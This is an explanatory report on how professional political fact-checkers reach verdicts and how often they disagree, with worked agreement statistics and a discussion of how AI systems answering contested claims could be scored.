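# AI verdicts on political claims when expert fact-checkers disagree

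## How political fact-checks are made and what it means for them to disagree

Political fact-checking is a branch of journalism in which a reporter takes a factual statement by a politician or another public figure, looks for evidence on it and publishes a judgement of its accuracy. The statement, with its speaker and date, is the claim. The judgement is the verdict, and the organisation or journalist that publishes it is the fact-checker. Very many people now ask an AI system for a verdict instead of looking up a published one.

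Suppose someone asks an AI system about a claim that two reputable fact-checkers have rated differently. The system could side with one of them, choose a rating in between, describe the dispute or decline to answer. It is not obvious which response is best, or how an outsider could tell whether the system had done well. Evaluators usually grade an AI system by comparing its answers with an answer key, but in this case the fact-checkers who would supply the key disagree.

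Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, an archived guide from an online encyclopedia of American politics, describes a dispute over a senator's claim that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll at issue, 40% of Americans called themselves conservative, 35% moderate and 21% liberal. The fact-checker PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later lowered it to Half True. Brooks Jackson, co-founder of a rival, FactCheck.org, wrote in 2012 that his organisation would have called it false, though he noted that conservatives were the largest of the three groups. Both sides accepted the poll but disagreed about whether a verdict should grade the senator's words or the point he was making with them.

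### Who publishes verdicts in late 2026

The Florida newspaper now called the *Tampa Bay Times* created PolitiFact in 2007. The Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism school, acquired it in 2018, according to PolitiFact's account of its funding. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale from True to Pants on Fire. It remains fully active. It checked campaign advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections, and in November, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) noted, it opened its yearly readers' poll for the Lie of the Year.

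The Washington Post no longer runs its Fact Checker column, which gave false claims up to four "Pinocchios." The newspaper dropped it after Glenn Kessler, who had written it since 2011, took a buyout in July 2025 (Ryan 2026, *2026 census*). Comparisons between PolitiFact's ratings and the Post's can therefore only cover claims from the summer of 2025 or earlier.

FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, has operated since 2003. It explains in prose what is wrong with a claim but gives no rating. Jackson's reason was that there is "no agreed method for determining the precise degree of mendacity" in a statement that is neither clearly true nor provably false.

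Snopes began by checking viral myths and still covers them alongside politics. Advertising no longer covers its costs. Early in 2026 its chief executive, Richmond, said it needed 15,000 paying members to break even (*Snopes reaches 14,000 paying members, 94% of the way to break-even goal*). It was still publishing around September, when a conservative website published a column mocking one of its recent checks (extract in Welborn (2026), *The Professional Fact-Check Is Dead*).

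Full Fact is a British charity whose trustees include supporters of the three main parties of the time, Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. It lost its Google funding, which was more than a third of its income, and cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, at the end of 2025. In *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026), its head of public affairs said it was probably producing fewer fact-checks than a year before.

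Ryan, who keeps the count for the Duke Reporters' Lab, found 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. But the supply of professional verdicts has begun to shrink. In 2025, ten projects opened and more than thirty stopped.

### From a statement to a rating

Fact-checkers start by choosing a claim, and each organisation does this differently. PolitiFact's staff ask whether a statement is verifiable, whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong, whether it matters, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. They try to cover both parties "without keeping count", and they check the party in power more often. This is PolitiFact's own description, given in *PolitiFact* (Bigot, 2020), an assessment for the International Fact-Checking Network. The network certifies fact-checkers against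 a code of principles and belongs to the same institute that owns PolitiFact. FactCheck.org's staff go through transcripts of talk shows, speeches and advertisements, and try to spend equal time on Republicans and Democrats. Snopes editors look at what readers type into the site's search box, send in by email or share on social media.

Next, a reporter gathers evidence, normally starting by asking the speaker for support. PolitiFact and FactCheck.org place the burden of proof on the person who made the claim, so a speaker who offers nothing starts at a disadvantage. Reporters then turn to official statistics, voting records, budget analyses and outside experts. PolitiFact's reporters consult experts often and FactCheck.org's do so less, while Kessler preferred to rely on his decades of experience covering Washington.

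Two habits at this stage affect later comparisons of verdicts. First, FactCheck.org drops a claim when the speaker's evidence confirms it, according to *Our Process* (2025), its account of its own method. A claim that PolitiFact rates True will therefore seldom have a counterpart at FactCheck.org, and the absence may reflect agreement rather than a lack of interest. Second, fact-checkers read each other's work. A PolitiFact research checklist tells reporters to see whether anyone has already checked the claim, and lists the Post's column and FactCheck.org among the sources its staff read. This is sensible journalism, but it means that when two fact-checkers agree, one of them may have started from the other's work.

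The last step is deciding the verdict. At PolitiFact, the reporter proposes a rating and three editors discuss it. Lucas Graves, a researcher who sat in on 25 of these meetings, reported that two of the three must agree, though they usually reach unanimity. Most meetings took 10 to 15 minutes, but a few took hours, and in one case the editors had to replace a colleague who could not decide. At FactCheck.org, up to four people who did not work on the reporting review the text, and at Snopes at least one editor does. Kessler applied what he called a "reasonable man" standard, and he might give a politician more Pinocchios for repeating a figure that fact-checkers had already debunked, so two speakers could receive different ratings for the same false statement.

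Readers cannot tell from a published rating, such as Half True, whether the three editors agreed immediately or two outvoted the third after a long discussion.

### Verdicts by the million

AI systems began fact-checking in public on X, formerly Twitter. Since 7 March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok, the assistant built by Elon Musk's company xAI, under someone else's post and ask whether it is true. Grok replies in the same thread. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the first twelve weeks and found that 17.8% of the requests asked it to verify something. Politics was the most common subject, at 38%. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account, and Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two accounts between February and September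 2025.

That is roughly 7,000 a day. PolitiFact told its assessor in 2020 that it generally published two to six fact-checks a day, five days a week. The AI systems also reached their verdicts without most of the process described above, including the call to the senator's office and the editors' vote.

AI systems also compete with professional fact-checkers for readers. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, complained at the field's annual conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models. Professional fact-checkers are also taking on the work of evaluating these systems. Full Fact has taken a £400,000 grant to build a benchmark for the accuracy and reliability of large language models, the type of AI system behind Grok and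 ChatGPT.

### What stands in for the truth

Ground truth is the correct answer against which a verdict is scored. It is sometimes available, as when public records show how a senator voted on a bill. For the claim about a conservative majority, the percentage can be checked against the poll, but there is no record of whether "Half True" was the correct rating.

Researchers therefore use fact-checkers in its place. A panel is a set of fact-checkers who judged the same claims independently. To get a single answer key from a panel, researchers must combine its verdicts on each claim into a pooled label by taking the majority, the mean or the median. The choice of method can change the label. If two members of a panel rate a claim False and the third rates it Mostly True, the majority and the median are both False. But if PolitiFact's six ratings are numbered from 1 (Pants on Fire) to 6 (True),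 the mean of 2, 2 and 5 is 3, or Mostly False, which no member gave.

An AI system can also state how sure it is. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it calls false with 80% confidence should be false. Nobody can check that directly without ground truth, but one can check whether the panel rated about 80% of those claims False. This measures how well the system's confidence matches the panel's verdicts, and a system could be very good at predicting those verdicts while remaining overconfident about whether the claims are false.

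### Agreement beyond chance

How much weight a panel can bear depends on how far its members agree, and the simple percentage of matching verdicts overstates it. Take two checkers who each rate the same 100 claims as true or false:

| | Checker B: false | Checker B: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A: false | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Checker A: true | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 claims, so raw agreement is 80%. But each of them says "false" 70% of the time. Had they handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have said false on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the claims and both true on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance alone would have produced 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the checkers actually covered:

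κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The line between good and bad values is a matter of convention. Two research assistants who labelled 500 of the Grok exchanges for Bobek and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.673 on what the user wanted and 0.558 on the topic. The researchers call the first substantial agreement and the second moderate. By the same convention, the two checkers in the table agree moderately.

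Kappa depends heavily on the mix of claims. If the two checkers still split on 20 claims, 10 each way, but both call the other 80 false, raw agreement is still 80%. Each checker now says "false" 90% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Real collections can be just as lopsided. Of the 83 fact-checks listed in autumn 2026 under PolitiFact's *Artificial intelligence* heading, 75 were False or Pants on Fire. When nearly all the claims are false, two checkers can agree most of the time without giving much evidence that they can tell true claims from false ones. A kappa is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the mix of verdicts.

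Krippendorff's alpha does the same job from the other end, by counting disagreements:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement in the table is 0.20. Pooling all 200 verdicts and pairing them at random gives an expected disagreement of 0.42, so alpha is 0.53, almost the same as kappa. But alpha works with any number of raters, even when some of them skipped claims, and it can count a near miss as less than a full disagreement. Cohen's kappa in its basic form compares only two raters who have both rated everything, and it treats True against Mostly True as no better than True against False. Studies of fact-checkers usually need alpha's flexibility because fact-checkers skip most of one another's claims and many of them use graded scales.

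### Agreeing, being right, and being matched

Kappa and alpha measure whether experts agree, but high agreement is only partial evidence that the experts are right. Two fact-checkers may both be wrong because they relied on the same incorrect official figure. Their agreement is weaker evidence still if one of them began by reading the other's article. Disagreement also does not necessarily mean that one of them made an error. PolitiFact and Jackson could both defend their verdicts on the conservative majority because they applied different standards to the same facts.

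How well an AI system can match the experts depends on how much they agree with one another. A system that reproduces Checker A's verdict on all 100 claims in the table scores 100% against A but only 80% against B. No system can match both checkers on the 20 claims where they disagree, since every answer of "true" or "false" contradicts one of them. The highest possible average score across the two checkers is therefore 90%.

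An AI system can also score very well on agreement with fact-checkers without assessing the claims itself, by finding the published fact-check and repeating its rating. If it instead finds a voting record that both fact-checkers missed and changes its verdict accordingly, its score will fall.

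## Fixing the claim and choosing a rating scale

Fact-checkers can reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence because they interpret a claim differently. In a 2014 column Ben Carson, a surgeon who later joined Donald Trump's cabinet, wrote that "anyone caught involved in voter fraud" should be deported and lose his citizenship. People later posted on Facebook that Carson wanted to take citizenship away from illegal immigrants who voted. Working from the same column, Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the Facebook claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact took it to mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found the case while comparing the two organisations' archives for *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*.

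An AI system also has to choose a reading, and its answer should make that choice plain. It also has to decide which date's evidence to use. On 9 April 2021 Snopes rated as Unproven a rumour that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False. PolitiFact's policy is to judge a statement by the information available when the speaker made it, according to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), a guide by the site's founding editor. That is fair to the speaker, but someone who asks an AI system about the same statement years later probably wants to know whether it is true, not whether it was reasonable at the time, and by then there may be evidence that the speaker could not have had.

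### Claims that may have no single verdict

Some claims are hard to rate even after their wording and date are settled. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued that fact-checkers rate many such claims anyway. They objected to fact-checkers treating a statement that contains several facts as a single fact, rating causal claims, and calling predictions accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They thought these practices rested on a naive assumption that political facts are unambiguous, so that a politician who contradicts the fact-checker's version must be more or less lying.

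The complaint about compound statements is the easiest to test. If a politician makes five assertions and gets a single Half True, a reader may conclude that each one is half true, when some are true and others false. PolitiFact openly gives compound statements a single rating. Adair says its policy is to look at the individual pieces and then rate the overall accuracy.

Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, measured how often PolitiFact gives several assertions a single rating. They randomly sampled 66 of its national fact-checks from each year between 2007 and 2019, 858 in all, and found that 279 (33%) did this. In one, PolitiFact gave a rating of Mostly True to Senator Amy Klobuchar's claim that millions of Americans need mental health care, that Iowa has only 64 public psychiatric beds, and that other states are in a similar position. The first assertion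 was true, and the second was about right, depending on how one counts beds. The third looks doubtful, since Iowa had two beds per 100,000 people and the country as a whole had 11.7.

The 33% figure is rough because Nieminen and Sankari counted some fact-checks that quoted several assertions but rated only one, and left out compound claims in which every part was true. They knew of no experiment on how readers interpret a rating of a compound claim, so the harm is plausible but unmeasured. The objection is still a good one, and fact-checkers could address most of it by rating the parts separately.

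Uscinski and Butler also saw that splitting does not always work. Suppose a speaker gives the average salary of politicians and the average salary of teachers. Both figures are right, but the two jobs are not comparable in the way the speaker implies, so rating each figure True misses the point of the remark. Nieminen and Sankari suggest rating the comparison as a separate claim. That seems right to me as a procedure, but somebody still has to decide what the speaker was implying.

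Predictions are different. In 2012 Mitt Romney said that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal would soon overtake Britain's. Experts told PolitiFact that this could happen, and it rated the claim Mostly True. As Nieminen and Sankari point out, being plausible does not make a forecast mostly true. The experts' answers do support a related claim, that experts considered the forecast credible. A fact-checker or an AI system can rate that claim without knowing the future.

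Nieminen and Sankari judged 92 of the fact-checks, or 11%, to be about claims that nobody can check in practice, including predictions, vague statements, opinions and reports of personal experience. Both researchers coded a fifth of the sample, and they agreed less on whether a claim was checkable (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70) than on whether it was compound (0.92). On vagueness alone, the alpha was 0.53. A reviewer of their article questioned one of their examples, Trump's statement that he had been tougher on Russia than Barack Obama, arguing that fact-checkers often make reasoned judgements without an agreed standard. An AI system that declines all "uncheckable" claims would therefore still be taking sides in a dispute among experts.

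Nieminen and Sankari did not test the objection to causal claims. Someone who says that a tax cut created a million jobs is comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cut, which nobody observed. Economists can estimate the difference, but they often disagree, and a rating such as Half True is a poor way to report a range of estimates. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, argues that fact-checkers should stick to claims they can objectively test. If that rules out all causal claims, it goes too far, because fact-checkers could not reject the claim that vaccines cause autism, despite very strong evidence against it. It would be better to rate how well the evidence supports the causal link.

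The criticism that fact-checkers see lies everywhere has the least support. Nieminen and Sankari found no fact-check in their sample that accused a speaker of lying, although PolitiFact does name an annual Lie of the Year.

### What agreement can prove

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from anecdotes, some of them from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. In her own study, fact-checkers agreed with one another to a high degree. One would expect them to disagree more if their methods were as arbitrary as the critics said.

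According to Poynter (2017), she treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same when measuring agreement, because she had found little correspondence between PolitiFact's scale and the Post's. Her result therefore supports the view that fact-checkers can agree on whether something is wrong with a claim, but it provides little evidence about whether they can agree on how wrong it is.

Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases, and that Amazeen had not dealt with predictions or causal claims. He was right that we can't tell from agreement alone whether fact-checkers share a bias or share access to the truth. That is a reason to examine the basis for their agreement on each claim, since it varies.

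In 2011 Democrats said that Republicans had "voted to end Medicare", the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. The Republicans had backed a plan by Representative Paul Ryan to move it to a privatised system. *Fact-checking in the Echo Chamber Nation* (Adair, 2011) defends PolitiFact by noting that PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Post all called the claim false and listed it among the year's biggest falsehoods. Few of the roughly 1,500 people who emailed PolitiFact agreed with it.

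A commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute explains that the argument was hard to settle because it depended on what "Medicare" means. The Ryan plan would have kept Medicare if the word means that the government helps older people pay for health care, but ended it if the word means a system in which the government itself is the insurer. The three fact-checkers agreed because they used a similar definition, and a fourth who used it too would have added almost no new information. Simple partisanship doesn't explain the dispute either, since the Cato commentary favoured the Ryan plan and still found the Democrats' claim arguably true.

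Graves (2017), in *Anatomy of a fact check*, defends fact-checkers on other grounds. Having worked alongside them, he argues that they reach a verdict by judging how well the evidence fits together, and seldom by checking a statement against a single plain fact. This is a fair description of how careful people handle messy questions. The method helps when sources are incomplete or contradict each other, but more sources would not have settled which definition of Medicare to use.

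Amazeen's wider conclusion still holds. Many political claims are plainly deceptive, and Uscinski and Butler's examples do not show that fact-checkers cannot identify them. The critics' lasting contribution is a list of claims that need rewording, splitting or defining before anyone rates them.

### A 21% pay raise for Congress

In March 2022 Congress passed a $1.5 trillion spending bill, and social media users complained that its members had given themselves a 21% pay raise. PolitiFact rated this False in *Claim is false that members of Congress got a pay raise* (Curet, 2022). Snopes rated it Mostly False in *Did Congress ‘Give Itself a 21% Raise’ in 2022?*. The News Literacy Project, an educational charity, labelled it Misleading. Gigafact, which publishes yes-or-no answers, answered no. FactCheck.org, which doesn't usually give ratings, explained the error in *Spending Bill Includes Pay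 Raise for Staffers, Not Members of Congress*.

Lee and colleagues use this claim as an example of a rating difference caused by a difference in focus, and they found 59 such differences. They swap the two ratings, reporting False for Snopes and Mostly False for PolitiFact. This small error in a published study shows why anyone who builds an answer key should check it against the original pages.

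The claim has at least three parts:

| Part | Evidence | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Members' salaries rose by 21% | The salary has been $174,000 since 2009, and the bill continued the freeze | False |
| Congress raised its office budgets by 21% | The House allowance rose from $640 million to $774.4 million, or 21%; the Senate's rose from $461 million to $486.3 million, or 5% | True of the House only |
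| Members enriched themselves while voters faced high prices | The allowance pays for staff, travel and office costs, and members may not spend it on themselves | Misleading |

PolitiFact and Snopes agree about the salaries and about the House allowance. They differ over how much credit a false claim about pay should get because office budgets did rise. Curet gave it none, while Snopes gave it a little because members had voted for the 21% budget increase. PolitiFact's own definitions would have allowed either rating, since the claim is "not accurate", which fits False, but also contains an element of truth, which fits Mostly False.

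Checking the claim part by part also reveals a detail that the ratings leave out. Snopes wrote that members of Congress had raised their operating budgets by 21%, but its own figures show that only the House raised them by that much. The two chambers' allowances together grew by about 14.5%.

The third part is the hardest. FactCheck.org expected the larger budgets to bring raises for House staff, some of whom could already earn more than the members they worked for. It also quoted an article on a partisan website that admitted the bill contained no raise for members but complained that members were notorious for putting relatives on the payroll. FactCheck.org did not pursue that accusation, which is a different claim and would require payroll records to check.

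### What the scales measure

A rating scale looks like a ruler, with truth at one end and falsehood at the other. The written definitions are less orderly. Those for PolitiFact come from Adair, and those for the Post from Ballotpedia:

| Scale | Rating | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| | Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
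| | Half True | Partially accurate, but omits important details or lacks context |
| | Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts |
| | False | Not accurate |
| | Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |
| Washington Post | Geppetto check mark | True |
| | One Pinocchio | Selective or exaggerated, but with no outright falsehood |
| | Two Pinocchios | Significant omissions or exaggerations, with or without a factual error |
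| | Three Pinocchios | Significant factual error or obvious contradiction |
| | Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |

On PolitiFact's scale, True and Mostly True statements are both accurate and differ only in how much context is missing. False and Pants on Fire statements are both inaccurate and differ in how ridiculous they are, which comes close to a judgement of the speaker. The Post's scale also mixes accuracy with other criteria. A politician could earn two Pinocchios without saying anything untrue, and Kessler added Pinocchios for repeating a debunked figure, which made blame an explicit part of the rating. Because literal accuracy, missing context and blame all affect the same rating, a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell which of them determined it.

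The definitions also depend on words such as "significant" that two careful editors can apply differently. Nieminen and Sankari, for example, could not say whether two PolitiFact ratings were consistent. PolitiFact rated Nancy Pelosi's claim that the House had never sued a sitting president True, while noting that she had understated past clashes between the two branches. It rated Trump's claim that the increase in murders in American cities was the biggest in 45 years only Mostly True, mainly because he had left out the long decline beforehand.

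Rating definitions also change. Adair originally defined a Half True statement on PolitiFact as "accurate" but lacking important details. By 2013, "accurate" had become "partially accurate". The rating now called Mostly False was originally called Barely True and had almost the same definition. Anyone who trains or tests an AI system on PolitiFact's whole archive mixes these versions.

Converting between scales is even harder. Kessler's guide says that one Pinocchio can be read as "mostly true". Angie Drobnic Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter that one Pinocchio could match Mostly True or Half True, and that two could match Half True or Mostly False.

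Snopes has a five-step scale from True to False, plus categories such as Miscaptioned, Satire, Scam and Outdated that describe what kind of problem a claim has. A genuine photograph with a false caption is Miscaptioned, and it would be odd to call it 50% true. FactCheck.org makes a similar distinction in prose. Its editors are careful, according to the American Press Institute, to call a statement taken out of context "misleading" and to keep "false" for other errors.

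Adair has come to accept part of this criticism. In *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), published by the Duke Reporters' Lab, he concedes that reducing a complex fact-check to Half True is subjective, and he cheerfully calls his meter a gimmick. He defends it as a service to readers who will not read a 1,000-word article. This is a serious argument, and it applies more strongly to people who ask an AI system a quick question.

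Researchers in automated fact-checking have tried other labels. AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos released in 2023, has four: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. "Not enough evidence" would have suited the DMX rumour on the day Snopes checked it. The last label covers two different situations, good sources contradicting each other and a speaker selecting accurate facts to mislead. The Medicare claim fits neither very well, because the sources agreed about what was in the Ryan plan and people disagreed about a word. AmbiFC, a dataset by Glockner and colleagues, keeps the differing judgements of the people who labelled each claim against Wikipedia passages, so researchers can study ambiguous claims without forcing each into a single category.

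### Four ways for an AI system to answer

The simplest design gives one label. People understand it, and evaluators can compare it directly with published ratings. But a user who sees "Mostly False" beside the pay-raise claim does not learn that the salary figure is wrong and the House budget figure is right. The system also has to choose between False and Mostly False, and an evaluator may mark it wrong for a choice that has nothing to do with the facts.

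Rating each part separately solves that problem but creates others. A speaker can be right on every part and still mislead, as with the salaries of politicians and teachers, so the system must also rate the overall impression separately. The result also depends on how the system divides the claim. If it averaged the ratings, a politician could hide one important falsehood among nine trivial truths and be rated 90% accurate.

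A third possibility is a distribution over labels, for example 55% False, 40% Mostly False and 5% for everything else. This shows that two labels are close, but not the reason for the spread. Suppose a system gives both the DMX rumour, on the first day, and the Medicare claim a 50% chance of being true. The rumour's number reflects ignorance about an event, and a medical record could move it to 0 or 100%. Further research would not change the number for the Medicare claim, because the answer depends on the definition. Users would need to treat the two results differently, but they would see the same number for both.

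The system could instead list every label that a reasonable fact-checker might defend. For the pay-raise claim, the list would be False and Mostly False, which accurately summarises the disagreement. But it would not show which label is better supported, and somebody would have to decide which labels are defensible. Evaluators would also have to penalise long lists, because a system that always listed all six of PolitiFact's ratings would never be wrong. For the Medicare claim, a list containing both True and False would be useless unless the system attached a definition to each.

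For most political claims, the best answer probably assesses each part of the claim, then gives a single label and the standard behind it. For example, an AI could answer, "Members' salaries did not rise. House office budgets rose 21%, and the Senate's rose 5%. As a statement about members' pay, the claim is false." A user can read that in a few seconds, and someone who thinks the office budgets deserve partial credit can see where they disagree. Such answers are harder to evaluate, because fact-checkers rarely publish ratings for the separate parts of a claim. In this example, only the last sentence can be compared with a professional verdict.

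## Measuring how far professional fact-checkers agree

Published estimates of how often fact-checkers agree range from about 64% to nearly 100%, although most researchers have studied the same few American organisations. The estimates differ mainly because the researchers counted different things as agreement. Fact-checkers quite often split between Half True and Mostly False on the same claim, but almost never between True and False. It is debatable whether a split between Half True and Mostly False is a disagreement.

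### Agreeing that something is wrong

The highest figures are Amazeen's. She collected claims from television advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns that at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post's Fact Checker had examined. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists the results for each combination:

| Fact-checkers | Claims, 2008 | Agreement | Claims, 2012 | Agreement |
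|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 100% | 17 | 100% |
| FactCheck.org and the Post | 9 | 100% | 49 | 98% |
| The Post and PolitiFact | 2 | 100% | 19 | 95% |
| FactCheck.org and PolitiFact | 36 | 98% | 12 | 100% |
| Total | 53 | | 97 | |

That is about three disagreements in 150 claims. Some of the percentages are based on very few claims (only two for the Post and PolitiFact in 2008), but the overall result is clear.

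Because Amazeen treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same, she could include FactCheck.org, which gives no ratings.

Fact-checkers usually find fault with nearly everything they examine, which makes high raw agreement easier to reach. *Fact-check?* (2026), a comparison of professional fact-checkers with other correction systems, found that only 8.0% of the professionals' verdicts were True or Mostly True. The data came from a collection of 118,112 fact-checked claims from 39 organisations, which Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) describe in *FACTors*.

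If two fact-checkers each found 8% of claims accurate, they would agree on 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 85% of them by chance alone. Agreement of 98% would still be impressive, with a kappa of 0.86. But if each found only 2% accurate, chance agreement would be 96%, and the same 98% would give a kappa of just 0.49. The institute's table leaves out how many of the advertising claims were accurate, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

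A larger study of Donald Trump's statements as president has a more severe version of the same problem. For *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (2023), Markowitz, Levine and colleagues took 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse and looked for each one in a Post database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump claims. Two of the researchers matched the statements by hand, looking for a few words in common, the same topic and dates no more than three days apart, and found about 77% of them. The team concluded that the two organisations agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false or misleading at all.

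The way they chose the statements made that conclusion hard to avoid. Each list contained only statements that its fact-checker had already faulted. If the Post had checked one of PolitiFact's Half True statements and found nothing wrong with it, the statement would not have been in the database, and the researchers would have recorded it as unchecked by the Post.

In a better test, they searched the Post's database of falsehoods for another 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found only one. The Post was trying to check everything Trump said, so the absence of the other 63 is some evidence that it found nothing wrong with them. This evidence is not conclusive, because they searched for identical wording and would have missed a statement that the Post had transcribed differently.

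Markowitz and colleagues also drew 100 PolitiFact checks at random and looked for other outlets' checks of the same statements. Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21, and in every case they agreed with PolitiFact on whether the statement was true. The four researchers then investigated ten of the statements themselves without consulting any published fact-checks. All four agreed on eight, but on the other two, one researcher thought the statement was false but that the evidence was too ambiguous to rate it false.

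These samples are small, but in all of them, two fact-checkers who examined the same claim nearly always agreed on whether something was wrong with it.

### Agreeing on how wrong it is

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared ratings from PolitiFact and the Post. She collected 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 Post checks of statements by 2016 presidential candidates. Two people then compared the headlines and found 77 statements that both organisations had checked.

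PolitiFact and the Post gave equivalent ratings to 49 of the 77 statements, or 64%, according to Altuncu and colleagues. An archived Wikipedia article, *Fact checking*, reports "about 92% agreement" because it also counts another 22 statements on which the ratings were close.

Lim's 2017 draft reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and concluded that there was "little agreement", according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites agreement "as low as 0.47" for the published version. Both figures are low by social science standards. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.8, with 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, as *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) notes. These thresholds are conventions he set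 for researchers who train assistants to apply one shared coding scheme. PolitiFact and the Post never had a shared scheme, so it is not surprising that they fell short of his standard.

The draft attracted headlines because it reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings". Poynter (2017) checked the underlying table and found no such cases. On a five-point scale, PolitiFact and the Post had never given the same statement a 1 and a 5, or even a 1 and a 4. Lim had counted ratings as opposite after splitting the scale in half, with Half True and two Pinocchios on the true side and Mostly False and three Pinocchios on the false side. In four of the 14 cases, PolitiFact had rated the statement Mostly False and the Post had given it two Pinocchios. Kessler, who wrote the Post's column, said the line between two and three Pinocchios was fuzzy.

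Merging categories can therefore raise or lower agreement. Amazeen separated accurate statements from all others, a distinction on which fact-checkers rarely differ, and found very high agreement. Lim's draft divided the scale in the middle, where fact-checkers differ most, so small differences became contradictions. An AI developer who converts a six-step scale to true or false also has to choose where to divide it, and that choice will affect how much the experts appear to disagree.

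In the published paper, PolitiFact and the Post agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less well on statements in the Half True to Mostly False range. Lim thinks politicians' deliberately ambiguous language is part of the reason.

Markowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in Trump's statements. For the 109 statements that had both PolitiFact and Pinocchio ratings, the correlation between the two was 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Agreement was nearly perfect for statements that PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire, but for those it had rated Half True, the number of Pinocchios looked almost random.

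One of the statements was Trump's remark that he had "won awards on environmental protection". He had received an award for donating land in New York State after he did not build a golf course there. PolitiFact rated the statement Half True, and the Post gave it four Pinocchios, its worst ordinary rating. Both knew about the award but disagreed about how much credit to give him for one award when he had claimed several.

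The correlation of 0.45 probably understates how similar the two organisations' standards are. Leaving out the accurate statements removed the easiest cases, and a correlation usually falls when the data cover only part of a scale. This exclusion therefore lowered agreement on severity, although it raised agreement on the overall verdict. Most of the differences were also small, with only six statements rated two categories apart.

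Amazeen's work shows a similar contrast. Allen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.66 from her study of the 2008 advertisements when the comparison used graded scales. They describe it as a correlation between FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, but FactCheck.org has no graded scale, so it is unclear whose ratings she compared.

### 749 claims at Snopes and PolitiFact

Lee and colleagues made the largest comparison. They downloaded all 22,349 fact-checks that Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used a computer program to look for claims that appeared in both archives.

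The program scored each pair of claims from 0 to 1 for similarity, based on the words they shared and with more weight on unusual words. It treated a score of 0.5 or more as a match. The researchers had chosen this rule by trying several methods on Lim's hand-matched statements. Their *Matching claims appendix* (2023) reports that, on that test, 75% of the pairs the program matched were real matches, and it found 69% of all the real matches.

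Researchers matched 749 Snopes claims to corresponding PolitiFact claims. The two organizations had given the same rating to 521 of the pairs, or 69.6%, with Pants on Fire counted as False. Merging True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False raised agreement only to 74.2%.

They went through the remaining 228 differences by hand and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
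| Different rating systems | 98 | Snopes has labels such as Miscaptioned and Satire that PolitiFact lacks |
| Different focus | 59 | The 21% pay raise for Congress |
| Not the same claim | 57 | "Five people died" in the Capitol riot, and "only one person died on that day" |
| Different dates | 13 | The DMX vaccine rumour |
| Contradiction | 1 | Ben Carson on voter fraud |

On this basis they reported a single conflict in 749 claims. This is fair evidence that Snopes and PolitiFact rarely contradict each other outright, but the figure depends on accepting all the other explanations, some of which are much better than others.

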